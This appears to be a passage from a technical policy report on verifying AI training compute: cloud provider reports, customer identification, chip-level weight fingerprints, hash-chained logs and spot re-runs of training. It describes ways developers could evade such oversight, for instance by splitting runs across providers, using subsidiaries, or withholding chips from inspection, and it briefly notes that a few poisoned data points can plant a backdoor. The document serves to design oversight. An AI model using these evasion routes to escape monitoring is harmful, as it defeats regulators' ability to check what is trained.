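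If the regulator sets D at 600 terabytes, a thousand times below the figure for ordinary training, the algorithm still catches the 500-step version but misses the compressed one. Lowering D to 100 terabytes would catch both, but it would also catch ordinary backups. A developer who backed up twenty full checkpoints of this model with another company would send about 280 terabytes.

Seferis and Fist expected traffic timing to help link the sites, because sites that exchange updates after a fixed number of steps produce regular bursts. Kryś and colleagues doubt this, since a developer could vary the interval. Some newer methods don't produce bursts. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at every step, so data flows steadily. The coordinator merges whatever updates have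 arrived without waiting for slow sites. In one experiment, the number of sites repeatedly rose from four to as many as sixteen and fell again, to imitate the use of spare chips at quiet times of day. The job records from such a run would show clusters joining and leaving with no obvious pattern.

In other designs, the sites never hold exactly the same weights. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), written partly with separate organisations in mind, describes one where the weights differ slightly throughout training. To link those sites, a verifier would have to match the updates that one site sent with those that another received, because their checkpoints would not be identical.

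The sites don't have to connect to each other directly. Participants in Covenant-72B uploaded their updates to Cloudflare, a storage company, and downloaded everyone else's from there. A cloud provider's records would show traffic to and from Cloudflare but not to the other participants, so a verifier would also need Cloudflare's records.

### How far these methods had scaled by 2026

When Seferis and Fist judged that low-communication training might not scale, they cited experiments with models of up to 1 billion weights, trained on four servers with eight chips each. That evidence is now out of date, because Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues called it the largest collaborative run of its kind. It scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on a broad test of knowledge (67.1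 against 65.6) and lower on several other tests, though Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models had different training data.

Google has tested the approach between its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. In the accompanying paper, models of up to 9 billion weights did about as well on benchmarks as ordinarily trained ones.

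These runs are small by legal standards. Covenant-72B's training compute was about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and less than a two-hundredth of California's. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips.

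That forecast is about small companies and volunteers who pool spare machines. A developer who rents three large clusters already has the chips and only needs the method to work across three sites, where the loss in performance should be small. The published tests used models with far fewer than a trillion weights, so it is unknown whether the method works at that size, but a verifier would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

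Some of the work in a large run requires little exchange of updates. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in its hypothetical 10-gigawatt run to go to generating synthetic data and to reinforcement learning, which are easier to spread out than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, many machines use the current model to attempt problems, and a smaller group adjusts the weights according to the results. To train INTELLECT-2 this way, Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 machines. Making the attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the weights. A cloud provider could easily mistake those attempts for ordinary use of a finished model. The EU counts compute used to generate private synthetic data, and California counts compute used for reinforcement learning, so a verifier who looked only for exchanged updates would undercount the run's compute.

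### When an exchange is innocent

Seferis and Fist treat traffic leaving a training job as suspicious in itself, because a training run normally has no need to communicate with anything outside it. This is generally true of a run in one building, but OpenAI and Google have already trained models across several data centres, and Google now promotes low-communication training as a way to use spare chips wherever they are. Their rule, if applied strictly, would flag all of these runs.

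It would be better to compare the traffic with a declaration. Before a large run starts, the developer would register it and list the clusters it will use. Providers would report any training job that exchanged large amounts of data with a cluster not on the list. Developers would have to update the list when they added a site, which is a modest burden. A dishonest developer could still avoid being reported by keeping the traffic low, so the verifier would also need to know when jobs at different providers have the same customer.

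### Recognising the same customer

The algorithm for linking jobs starts from a customer identifier. If the three jobs in the example ran under three identifiers, the algorithm would produce three totals below 10²⁶ and never add them. Know-your-customer checks, which banks already carry out, are meant to prevent this. Ansari describes checks for cloud providers that cover a customer's identity, key staff, stated purpose and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it).

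Providers would need to ask who owns each customer because a developer could rent cluster A itself, cluster B through a research subsidiary and cluster C through a joint venture. If the providers recorded only the name on each contract, their records would show three customers. Resellers cause a similar problem, because the company that owns the chips may know only the reseller. The reseller would have to identify its own customers and pass on their identifiers with the job records.

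An auditor could also connect the jobs by looking for a common source of funds. The run in the example takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Three supposedly unrelated companies could not easily pay such bills without shared funding.

Adding up compute by customer would miss open runs such as Covenant-72B, however well providers knew their own clients, because anyone with the right hardware could join without approval. Software tested whether each contribution improved the model, but nobody had to identify the contributors. Covenant-72B was public, so a regulator could have asked its organisers about it, but a secret run set up the same way would be harder to trace.

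### What the providers would report

A provider could supply most of the necessary information from its billing and network records.

| Information | What it is for | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identifier | Connecting jobs at different providers | Which companies rent from which provider |
| Number and type of chips | Calculating the compute | The size of a customer's project |
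| Start and end times | Finding jobs that ran together or in sequence | When a new model is likely to appear |
| Total data exchanged with each outside address | Finding jobs that exchanged updates | A customer's partners and suppliers |

Egan and Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), propose that providers calculate operations from the chip-hours they already use for billing. They also suggest warnings when a customer reaches a set fraction of the legal threshold. With a warning at 10% of California's threshold, all three providers in the example would file a report, since their shares were 62%, 20% and 28% of the threshold. With a warning at 50%, only the provider of cluster A would. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a paper from the research group GovAI, also recommends monitoring use below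 the threshold, partly to reveal structuring.

Competing providers have good reason not to show each other their customer lists, and competition and privacy law may forbid it, so it makes more sense for them to report to a central body. In the United States, requiring plain figures may also be easier to defend in court. *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that the government can constitutionally require reports of objective measures such as processing power and training time, but that more invasive disclosure raises First Amendment problems.

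The reports do not need to name customers. Seferis and Fist suggest using customer identifiers instead, but do not explain how to create them. Hashing the customer's name would not be enough, because names are easy to guess. If each provider added its own random string to prevent guessing, the same customer would have a different hash at every provider.

A central registry could solve both problems. It would check each company once and give it a random number to use at every provider, plus a second number shared by all companies under the same owner. Providers would identify companies in their reports only by these numbers, and the registry would release a name only when the totals justified an inspection. The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code used in finance, is similar, but its public database shows companies' names and, for many, their parents.

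Alternatively, the regulator could give all providers the same secret key. Each provider would hash the key together with the customer's official registration number, so the same customer would always produce the same fingerprint. Providers would have to send their reports only to the regulator, because any provider that saw them could use the key to test guesses about a rival's customers.

Neither scheme would do much to hide the largest customers. Few companies rent 30,000 chips at once, so the size of a job might be enough to identify the customer.

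### Know-your-customer rules in 2026

The United States came closest to requiring these checks. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the government to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finalised them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. In 2024 California's legislature also passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a frontier model. The governor vetoed it, and SB 53, the law California adopted instead, contains no such requirement.

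Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on know-your-customer schemes was moving too slowly to deal with compute structuring. In April 2026, Ansari still rated the checks as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering work but no new research. He considers them straightforward for a single provider but difficult to coordinate, because a customer can divide its work among several providers or jurisdictions.

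Even a complete system of cloud reports would miss a developer that trained on its own unregistered chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends other measures against such training runs, including chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting, and thresholds for a cluster's memory and compute.

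## Activity logs and training transcripts

Reports from cloud providers would show how much compute each customer used, but not what the chips did with it. If a developer calls a training run a weather simulation, the chip-hours look the same. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed looking for evidence in the chips' own memory, and later work, including that of Baker and colleagues, builds on his scheme. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

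During training, each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights, called a shard. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, and training with different data or settings would almost certainly produce different values. A hash of the shard can therefore serve as a fingerprint of the training run.

### Shavit's scheme

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) pauses the chip, copies the shard and hashes it. The chip stores the hash, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
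2. The developer keeps the shard and the training transcript, and gives the verifier hashes of the transcript.
3. The verifier picks chips at random. At the data centre or a neutral site, inspectors check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer has to say which declared run it belongs to. It then loads the matching shard and transcript into a cluster that both sides trust.
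5. That cluster repeats a small part of the training and checks that the result comes close to the shard.

The random timing stops a developer from loading harmless weights just before each fingerprint.

A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes. In Shavit's worked example, a chip stores one every ten days, so five years of hashes would take up less than 6 kilobytes. The shards are far larger, and the developer has to keep exact copies because a re-run gives slightly different weights and therefore a different hash. The hash confirms that the developer has supplied the right shard, and the re-run tests whether the declared training could have led to it.

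The scheme also helps detect split runs. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. Suppose the developer in the three-cluster example used the clusters one after another and reported three separate runs. Cluster B's starting weights would already reflect 60 days of training, and the developer could not produce a seed that generates them. If a run openly builds on an existing model, its transcript would have to refer to that model's.

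### What exists in 2026

In April 2026, Ansari rated this kind of scheme as needing research, which on his scale means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. Some of the pieces exist, and inspecting data centres needs no new technology. Chips such as Nvidia's H100 can check that their firmware carries a valid signature, though Ansari sees a substantial gap between such commercial features and ones that would withstand a state with physical access to the chips. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source tool that issues a limited form of certificate linking a trained model to its code and data.

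The firmware that takes the fingerprints has no simple way to distinguish training from climate models and other scientific work that AI chips also run. Shavit would exempt some chips until someone solves this, so his guarantee covers only the rest. Many older chips lack the security features his scheme requires and may never get them.

Detecting false transcripts is also unsolved. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists as open problems both the verification of compute workloads and "proof of learning", the research that Shavit's transcript test draws on.

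### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a fraction f of the chips on the verifier's list took part in a forbidden run. A chip picked at random has a chance of 1 − f of being uninvolved. If the verifier picks n chips independently, the chance that all of them are uninvolved is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one involved chip is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 300, (1 − f)ⁿ is about 0.05, so P is about 95%. A 95% chance takes about 3/f inspections, or 3,000 for a run that used 0.1% of the chips. The total number of chips affects these results only through f. The 55,000 chips in the three-cluster example would be 1% of a stock of 5.5 million.

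This assumes that every chip involved in the run holds a fingerprint of it. If a chip takes r fingerprints a day on average and works on the run for t days, the probability that it holds at least one from the run is 1 − e^(−rt), and the verifier should multiply f by that probability. At one fingerprint every ten days, the probability is 95% after 30 days but 63% after ten.

A developer gains little by trying to avoid detection with a different number of chips. Using fewer chips for longer gives the verifier more rounds of inspection. In Shavit's calculations, doing so lowered the chance of detection by less than 5%, even for runs a hundred times as long. Using more chips for less time does not help at all, because the expected number of fingerprints stays the same and they are spread across more chips.

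Compute limits are harder to check, because a fingerprint shows a breach only if the run had already passed the limit when the chip took it. If the chip took it earlier, the developer could claim that training stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, and suggests that verifiers check against a lower limit than the legal one. If the three clusters worked in sequence, the run would pass California's threshold on about day 25 of cluster C's 40 days, so only fingerprints from about the last 15 days would show a run above the threshold.

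Shavit estimated in 2023 that catching any run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a world with ten million AI chips would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite, so the world has probably passed ten million since. Raising the limit to 10²⁶ FLOP would cut the number of inspections to about a tenth.

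### Separate samples and refusals

Now suppose that ten operators own 100,000 chips between them, and that 1,000 of these took part in a forbidden run.

| Arrangement | Chance of finding at least one involved chip |
|---|---|
| 300 inspections drawn from one combined list | 95% |
| 30 at each of ten equal operators, involved chips spread evenly | 95% |
| 30 at each of ten equal operators, all involved chips at one of them | 96% |
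| 30 at only one of the ten, involved chips spread evenly | 26% |
| 30 at each operator, but one owns 91,000 chips, including all the involved ones | 28% |
| 300 from one combined list, but operators may refuse any 15 | Almost 0% |

Sampling each operator separately doesn't reduce the chance of detection if each operator's share of the inspections matches its share of the chips and someone combines the results. A regulator who sees only one operator has a 26% chance of detecting a violation. Ten regulators would need 3,000 inspections in all for each to reach 95% alone. Giving every operator the same number of inspections makes cheating harder to detect at the largest one. Shavit proposes treating companies that pool their chips as a single prover.

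An operator must not choose which of its chips are sampled, because it could leave out the ones it wants to hide. But if the verifier chooses, the operator may suspect it of targeting a particular customer. They can avoid both problems by drawing the sample at random. The operator commits to its list of chips, each side commits to a secret random number, and then both reveal their numbers. The sum determines the sample, so neither side controls it.

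Refusals reduce the chance of detection much more when operators choose which chips to withhold. If random breakdowns prevent operators from presenting 5% of the chips drawn, the chance of detection falls only to 94%. But only about three of 300 chips drawn will have taken part in the run, so operators who may refuse 15 can avoid detection by withholding the ones that did.

Shavit would treat refusing an inspection as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. A fair rule could still let an operator postpone an inspection for a few days, since the fingerprints stay on the chip. On rented clusters, the customer's contract would also have to permit inspections, or the operator could blame the customer for every refusal.

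### A log that nobody can quietly edit

The chips would hold only fingerprints. Job records and transcripts are files under the prover's control. A commitment fixes one finished file, but a log keeps growing, so the operator ties each new entry to everything before it:

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁ + entryᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the log's fingerprint after entry i, and the plus sign means joining two pieces of text. Changing entry 41 changes h₄₁ and every later fingerprint. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on recording what AI agents do, traces this linking to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

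Even with chaining, the operator could edit entry 41 and recalculate all the later fingerprints. To prevent this, it also has to send the latest fingerprint to the verifier at short intervals, so that it can edit unnoticed only the entries added since the last one it sent. A fingerprint is 32 bytes, so sending one every minute would use almost no bandwidth. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's compute twice a year to the US export-control agency or accredited auditors. If a provider sent no fingerprints between reports, it would have up to six months to alter the records behind each report.

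The verifier can also use its copy of the latest fingerprint to detect whether an operator has deleted entries from the end of the log. If there are several verifiers, they should compare copies, because an operator could keep two logs and show them to different verifiers.

Certificate Transparency, a public system that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity, already keeps such logs for billions of certificates. The log's keeper arranges the hashes in a tree by hashing each entry, joining the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating until one hash remains. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million takes about 20 hashes instead of the whole log. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result that 3 kilobytes of proof are enough for 80 million entries. An operator could show a verifier one job's record and keep the others private. *Fine-Grained Traceability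 for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) applies the method to machine-learning records, publishing only the final hash of each batch's tree.

An independent service can sign each entry's fingerprint together with the date and time, which proves that the entry existed by then but not how long it had existed. To show that an entry is recent, the operator can include in it a number that nobody could have predicted, such as the day's output from a public random-number service.

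A developer can also commit to its data and settings before training begins, so that it cannot later invent a transcript to fit a fingerprint. Shavit suggests this, and *OVIG* (2026), a blockchain-based protocol for checking training, requires it. The protocol records hashes of the starting model and the data on the blockchain in advance, along with the training rules and the number of steps. This approach works poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during training.

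### Logs kept by operators, developers and chips

| | Operator's log | Developer's transcript | Chip's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Customer, chips, hours, total traffic | Data, code, settings, checkpoints | Fingerprints of weights at random moments |
| Main gap | Which jobs formed one run | Runs that the developer hides | Everything between two fingerprints |
| Who could falsify it | The operator | The developer | Anyone who can tamper with the chip or its firmware |
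| State in 2026 | In everyday use for billing | Developers save many of the parts for their own use | A proposal |

Some cloud companies already protect their logs with hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's version, CloudTrail, still relies on trust in Amazon, so it doesn't help in a dispute involving Amazon.

The three kinds of log are most useful together. Suppose the operator's log shows 10,000 chips working for 40 days, but the developer's transcript accounts for only 25 of those days. If each chip stores one fingerprint every ten days on average, the chips should hold about 15,000 fingerprints from the other 15 days. The developer would have to explain any that inspectors found.

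Shavit mostly treats the prover as one party that owns the chips and trains the model. On a rented cluster, the shards would be stored on the operator's disks, although the weights belong to the developer. The cluster could encrypt each shard with the developer's key before the operator stores it. The operator would then be at fault if a shard were missing at an inspection, and the developer would be suspected if a shard were present but nobody could decrypt it.

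### Handing a checkpoint to another operator

When a training run moves from operator A to operator B, their records are useful together only if both describe the same checkpoint. To ensure this, A would hash the checkpoint, sign the hash along with the run's identifier and step number, and send a copy to the verifier. B would hash the file it received and compare the result with A's hash before loading anything. B would start only if the hashes matched, in which case it would also sign a receipt and put A's hash in the first entry of its log for the job.

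*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a similar design for a training pipeline that uses sound recordings. Each stage signs its output before the next one uses it, and training stops if the data set's hash does not match. The paper's code covers the data-set check within a single project. Companies passing checkpoints to each other would need contracts requiring both to follow the same steps.

If B has different chips, it may need to rearrange the checkpoint, for example into 1,000 shards instead of A's 2,000. B should compare the hashes before converting the checkpoint, then log the conversion program and a hash of the result. A verifier can repeat the conversion exactly because the program moves or rounds numbers by a fixed rule and involves no training.

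In a parallel split, each site might have only part of a checkpoint. If the model's layers are spread over several sites, each site can hash its own shards, and the coordinator can list the hashes in an agreed order and hash the list. The verifier can then confirm that B's shards belong to step 40,000 of the run, even though B never receives A's shards.

Even sites with full copies of the model hold different weights between exchanges. If B trains alone for 500 steps at a time, a fingerprint of its weights at step 250 won't match anything at A or the coordinator. The transcript therefore has to include what B received, the data it used and the update it sent back.

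### Retention periods, clocks and formats

In the sequential version of the three-cluster run, cluster A finishes 85 days before cluster C. If every operator deletes its records 90 days after its own job ends, A deletes its records only five days after the whole run ends. The retention period should therefore start when the whole run ends. Since A may not know when that is, a simpler rule would be to keep records for a fixed period longer than any likely run.

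Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some sensitive data for only a few days if no discrepancies appear, and storing it encrypted in its owner's country. A few days could be enough where a verifier checks continuously, but it is too short for training runs split across clusters, whose parts may look unrelated for months.

Storage is affordable even over long periods. A full checkpoint of the example's model takes about 14 terabytes. Over 145 days, saving one a day takes about 2,000 terabytes, and saving one an hour takes about 49,000. At a 2024 price for ordinary drives that Baker and colleagues cite, $90 for 2 terabytes, the drives would cost about $90,000 for daily checkpoints or $2.2 million for hourly ones. Professional storage is more expensive, but renting the chips would cost nearly $140 million.

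Differences between clocks barely affect the compute total, since five minutes is less than 0.01% of a 60-day job, but they can make events appear out of order. For example, A's log might show a checkpoint leaving at 14:02 while B's shows it arriving at 13:58. The hashes resolve this, because B could not have recorded A's hash before A produced the checkpoint.

Operators need to agree on formats in advance, because one may record a job that restarts six times as one entry and another may record it as seven. For hashing, *OVIG* prescribes a single way of writing each object as bytes.

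### False and missing entries

A chained log with trusted timestamps proves that an entry existed by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since. The entry could still have been false when it was written, so the verifier also needs other evidence, such as a re-run of the logged steps or the traffic fingerprints that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes.

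The log may also be incomplete. Numbering the entries lets a verifier detect a deleted entry, but not a job that was never logged. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a count of the activity certificates it has issued, in storage that the operator cannot alter. The verifier would send the chip a fresh random number, and the chip would return a signed message containing that number and the count, so the operator could not reuse an old answer. This works only if the verifier can trust the chip.

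In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a registry of chip use. The data centre records what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart warn that this last step is not trivial, and that most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of research.

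Cluster C, for example, has 9.6 million chip-hours in 40 days. If the registry accounts for 95% of them, 480,000 remain, enough for 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed. That is far below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but 29 clusters with the same gap could together reach it, so the verifier has to compare the total unexplained hours across all operators with the threshold. Chips will have been idle or broken for many of those hours, and operators will need a way to show this, such as power readings.

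## Re-running samples of declared work

A dated and signed log entry can still be false, so Shavit's scheme checks it by repeating a small part of the declared training. Researchers call this partial re-execution. Repeating a whole frontier run would cost as much as the original run.

### How a spot check works

*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, sets out the procedure:

1. The developer divides the run into segments of equal length and commits to the checkpoint at each boundary.
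2. Only then does a random number come out, which selects the segments to check.
3. For each selected segment, the developer hands over the starting checkpoint, the list of data batches and the ending weights, along with the hashes that tie them to the commitment.
4. The verifier trains from the starting checkpoint on those batches and calculates

e = (distance from the rerun's final weights to the claimed ones) ÷ (distance from the rerun's final weights to the starting ones)

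5. If e is below a set tolerance for every segment, the run passes.

The division matters because a segment late in training may barely change the weights. A fixed allowance could then be larger than the whole change, and almost any claim would pass. To set the tolerance, the verifier reruns segments of its own honest training, notes the largest error and adds a margin.

The starting checkpoint has to contain the weights, the running averages of past gradients, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator, because all of these affect the next step. *ReplayAudit* (2026) seals the full set for the fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights. In one test, a random draw selected ten steps to check. The first seven matched and the eighth did not, so the verifier stopped there, after replaying 34 steps in all. The fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added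 weights, which made it much easier to replay than full training.

If the three clusters in the run described earlier worked in sequence and saved a checkpoint every hour, the run would have 3,480 segments. Rerunning 300 of them would take 8.6% of the original compute, or about $12 million of chip time at the price assumed earlier. By the sampling formula for chip inspections, this would give about a 95% chance of catching a run in which 1% of the segments are false.

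Shorter segments cost less to rerun but need more checkpoints. Saving a checkpoint every six minutes instead of every hour would cut the cost of reruns to $1.2 million but raise the cost of drives from $2.2 million to $22 million. The total is lowest with a checkpoint about every 26 minutes, when reruns and drives cost around $5 million each. Together they come to about 7% of the cost of the original run.

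The 95% figure applies only if many segments are false. A record that leaves out a month of training might contain a single false segment, the one that spans the gap, and a sample of 300 from 3,480 would include it only 8.6% of the time. The verifier should therefore also measure how far the weights moved in every segment, which requires reading the checkpoints but no training, and always rerun the segments with the largest changes. Hourly fingerprints sent during the run would also reveal the missing month.

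When clusters train in parallel with few exchanges, the verifier can also check every merge, because merging takes very little arithmetic. With one exchange every 500 steps, the example has 600 merges. To check them all, the verifier would need the updates that the three clusters sent, about 3,600 terabytes in all. It could then re-run samples of the training between merges, which takes much more arithmetic.

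### Proof-of-learning and its successors

The approach goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues. Their proof consists of four ordered lists: the weights saved during training, the data points used at each step, signatures of those data, and other information such as the training settings. They wanted the proof to take less computation to check than to produce, to work for any kind of model, and to add little overhead to training.

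Later researchers showed that a dishonest prover could pass the checks in early versions, partly because the verifier had to tolerate small differences between honest runs.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two constraints. The developer commits to its random seed before training, so it cannot choose the randomness afterwards to support a false account. The verifier also checks whether a checkpoint predicts the text it has supposedly just seen unusually well, as a model should for a short time after training on a passage. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature. *SciCheck* adds a further constraint by revealing the sample only after the commitment.

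None of this proves that a false record cannot pass. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) points out that models may not always overfit in this temporary way, and that the method covers only supervised learning. The data test is also better at confirming declared data than at finding extra data, and *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that such tests rarely detect additions. This gap is serious because a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). Much of the later work has therefore tried to remove the tolerance.

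### Why two clusters get different numbers

Computers store most fractions and large numbers only approximately, so they round after nearly every operation, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. In a common 16-bit format, where the largest number is 65,504, adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. But if the chip adds −65,504 and 1 first, it rounds the result to −65,504 because the format can't represent −65,503. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

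Training involves enormous numbers of such sums, and different chips add in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which multiplying the same two four-number lists returns 0 on Nvidia's L40S chip and 0.0020 on its A100. Some chips also round once where others round twice, or treat extremely small numbers as zero. Random-number generators from different manufacturers produce different sequences even with the same seed.

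Two operators with the same chips can also get different results if their software differs. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models on A100s at two cloud companies and got identical results as long as the software matched. Switching between two versions of Nvidia's CUDA software changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. These tests covered only inference, or running a finished model. In training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow. Srivastava and colleagues found that models trained on different chips drifted steadily apart, even with the same seed and data order.

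Some operations give different results even when re-run on the same chip, because thousands of parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Programmers can avoid such operations, though this sometimes slows the computation.

Actual hardware errors should be a minor problem. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found between one and thirty memory errors per billion device-hours. At those rates, the 69 million chip-hours in the example would produce about two errors at most. However, the studies date from 2011 and 2015, before today's AI chips. A verifier who finds a mismatch can rerun the segment.

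### Getting an exact match

Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). They had the chips calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each operation. The chips differ only in the last few digits of the 64-bit result, so they nearly always round to the same number. Occasionally their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as 2.4999 rounds to 2 and 2.5001 rounds to 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice when its own result is close to the boundary.

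This worked for training ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and for fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long when the trainer recorded the choices, and the auditor's work took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the log took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for storing the weights. The auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded choices in each step, so it may be possible to make the logs much smaller. The experiments did not cover training spread over many chips.

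The largest exact replay since then comes from the company Gensyn. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as GPT-2. Anyone can rerun any step of its training on Nvidia chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors and get the same result to the last bit. The software adds numbers in the same order on every machine. Where machines differ in ability, it limits all of them to what the least capable one can do. For example, Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software makes the other chips do the same.

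The order of the training data does not depend on the number of chips, and a single machine can repeat a step that a whole cluster performed. No single machine could repeat the entire run, so Donaghy and colleagues invite many independent auditors to check a few steps each. If the auditors covered every step between them, they would also catch an isolated false segment that a random sample would probably miss.

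This kind of software would make it much easier to verify a run split between operators, since the verifier could rerun cluster C's work on chips like cluster A's. But all the operators would have to adopt it before the run began, and adding numbers in a fixed order slows the run somewhat. The model in the example is also about 600 times the size of OPEN-1B.

Badash and colleagues imitate the chip after training, so the original run doesn't have to change. They give the chip matrices whose large numbers cancel out only if it adds certain products first. The results reveal the order in which the chip adds, which an ordinary processor can then copy. In their tests, the processor exactly reproduced multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices from three generations of Nvidia chips. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in training, but nobody has yet used the method to replay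 a complete large run.

Liu and Sharma deal with rare false steps differently. Their software takes a small fingerprint of the weights after every update and replays randomly chosen updates as training proceeds. The fingerprint is designed so that a change to only a few weights will almost certainly alter it. A change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to affect many weights, which makes a replay more likely to expose the change. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training with the software took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory.

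However, the checking program runs on the trainer's own machines, and the practical version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or copy deliberately obscured code. That assumption may be good enough for the public research leaderboard that Liu and Sharma built, but a government with physical control of the machines would be much harder to guard against.

### Checks on machines that belong to strangers

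Volunteer computing projects have dealt with untrusted machines for more than twenty years. BOINC, the software behind SETI@home and many other scientific projects, can send the same job to two volunteers and accept the answer only if their results match. If they don't, it sends the job to a third. For calculations sensitive to rounding, a project can send the copies only to similar machines. Running every job twice doubles the compute, so BOINC can also duplicate only some of the jobs it gives to machines with a good record.

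Repeating a whole frontier run would cost far more than checking a sample, but comparing two copies makes it easy to settle who is wrong. Srivastava and colleagues adapted the verification game, in which the trainer and an auditor each arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a tree. If the final hashes differ, they compare the halves, then the quarters, and so on until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. For a run of 300,000 steps with a hash at every step, this takes about 19 comparisons, after which a judge has to rerun only one step.

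*Verde* (2025) applies the same idea to networks where several parties train the same model and a referee resolves their disputes. It uses Gensyn's reproducible operations, so honest parties get the same results even if their chips differ. The referee does little work, but the method needs at least two full training runs, an overhead of 100% or more, and at least one of the trainers must be honest. *Verde* warns that trainers may fail together if they rent from the same data centre. Cloud companies that answer to one government pose the same problem.

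Exact hashes would let a regulator combine the verification game with spot checks. An hourly segment in the example contains about 86 steps, so if an operator and a verifier disagreed about a segment, they could find the disputed step in seven comparisons.

Networks that rent strangers' machines to run models use a check that takes less computation. *TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider save a compressed record of the largest values in the model's final layer. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so the 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data in the earlier example would need about 80 terabytes. The verifier puts the finished text through the model and compares the values, allowing for differences between chips.

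Prime Intellect used TOPLOC to check the outside machines that generated attempts for its reinforcement-learning run. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating the text, and checking only random samples reduced the work further. The machines' operators were rewarded for valid work and penalised for invalid work, and they did not know which outputs would be checked.

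*TOPLOC* reports that it caught every change of model, prompt or number format in its tests, with no false alarms. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of this, reporting that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models missed smaller deviations, such as a model stored at lower precision. It also points out that such a check shows only that a text and the recorded values are consistent, so a provider could produce the text by some other means and calculate matching values afterwards.

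### Replaying a model's answers

An operator might declare that its chips are serving a chatbot when some of them are actually training a model. Re-running a sample of the chatbot's answers would test part of that claim.

A model scores every possible next token, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest result. If the provider and verifier share the random seed, the verifier can recreate the noise and should pick the same token. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When the tokens differ, the method measures the gap between their noisy scores. Rounding errors produce small gaps, while a different model often produces larger ones.

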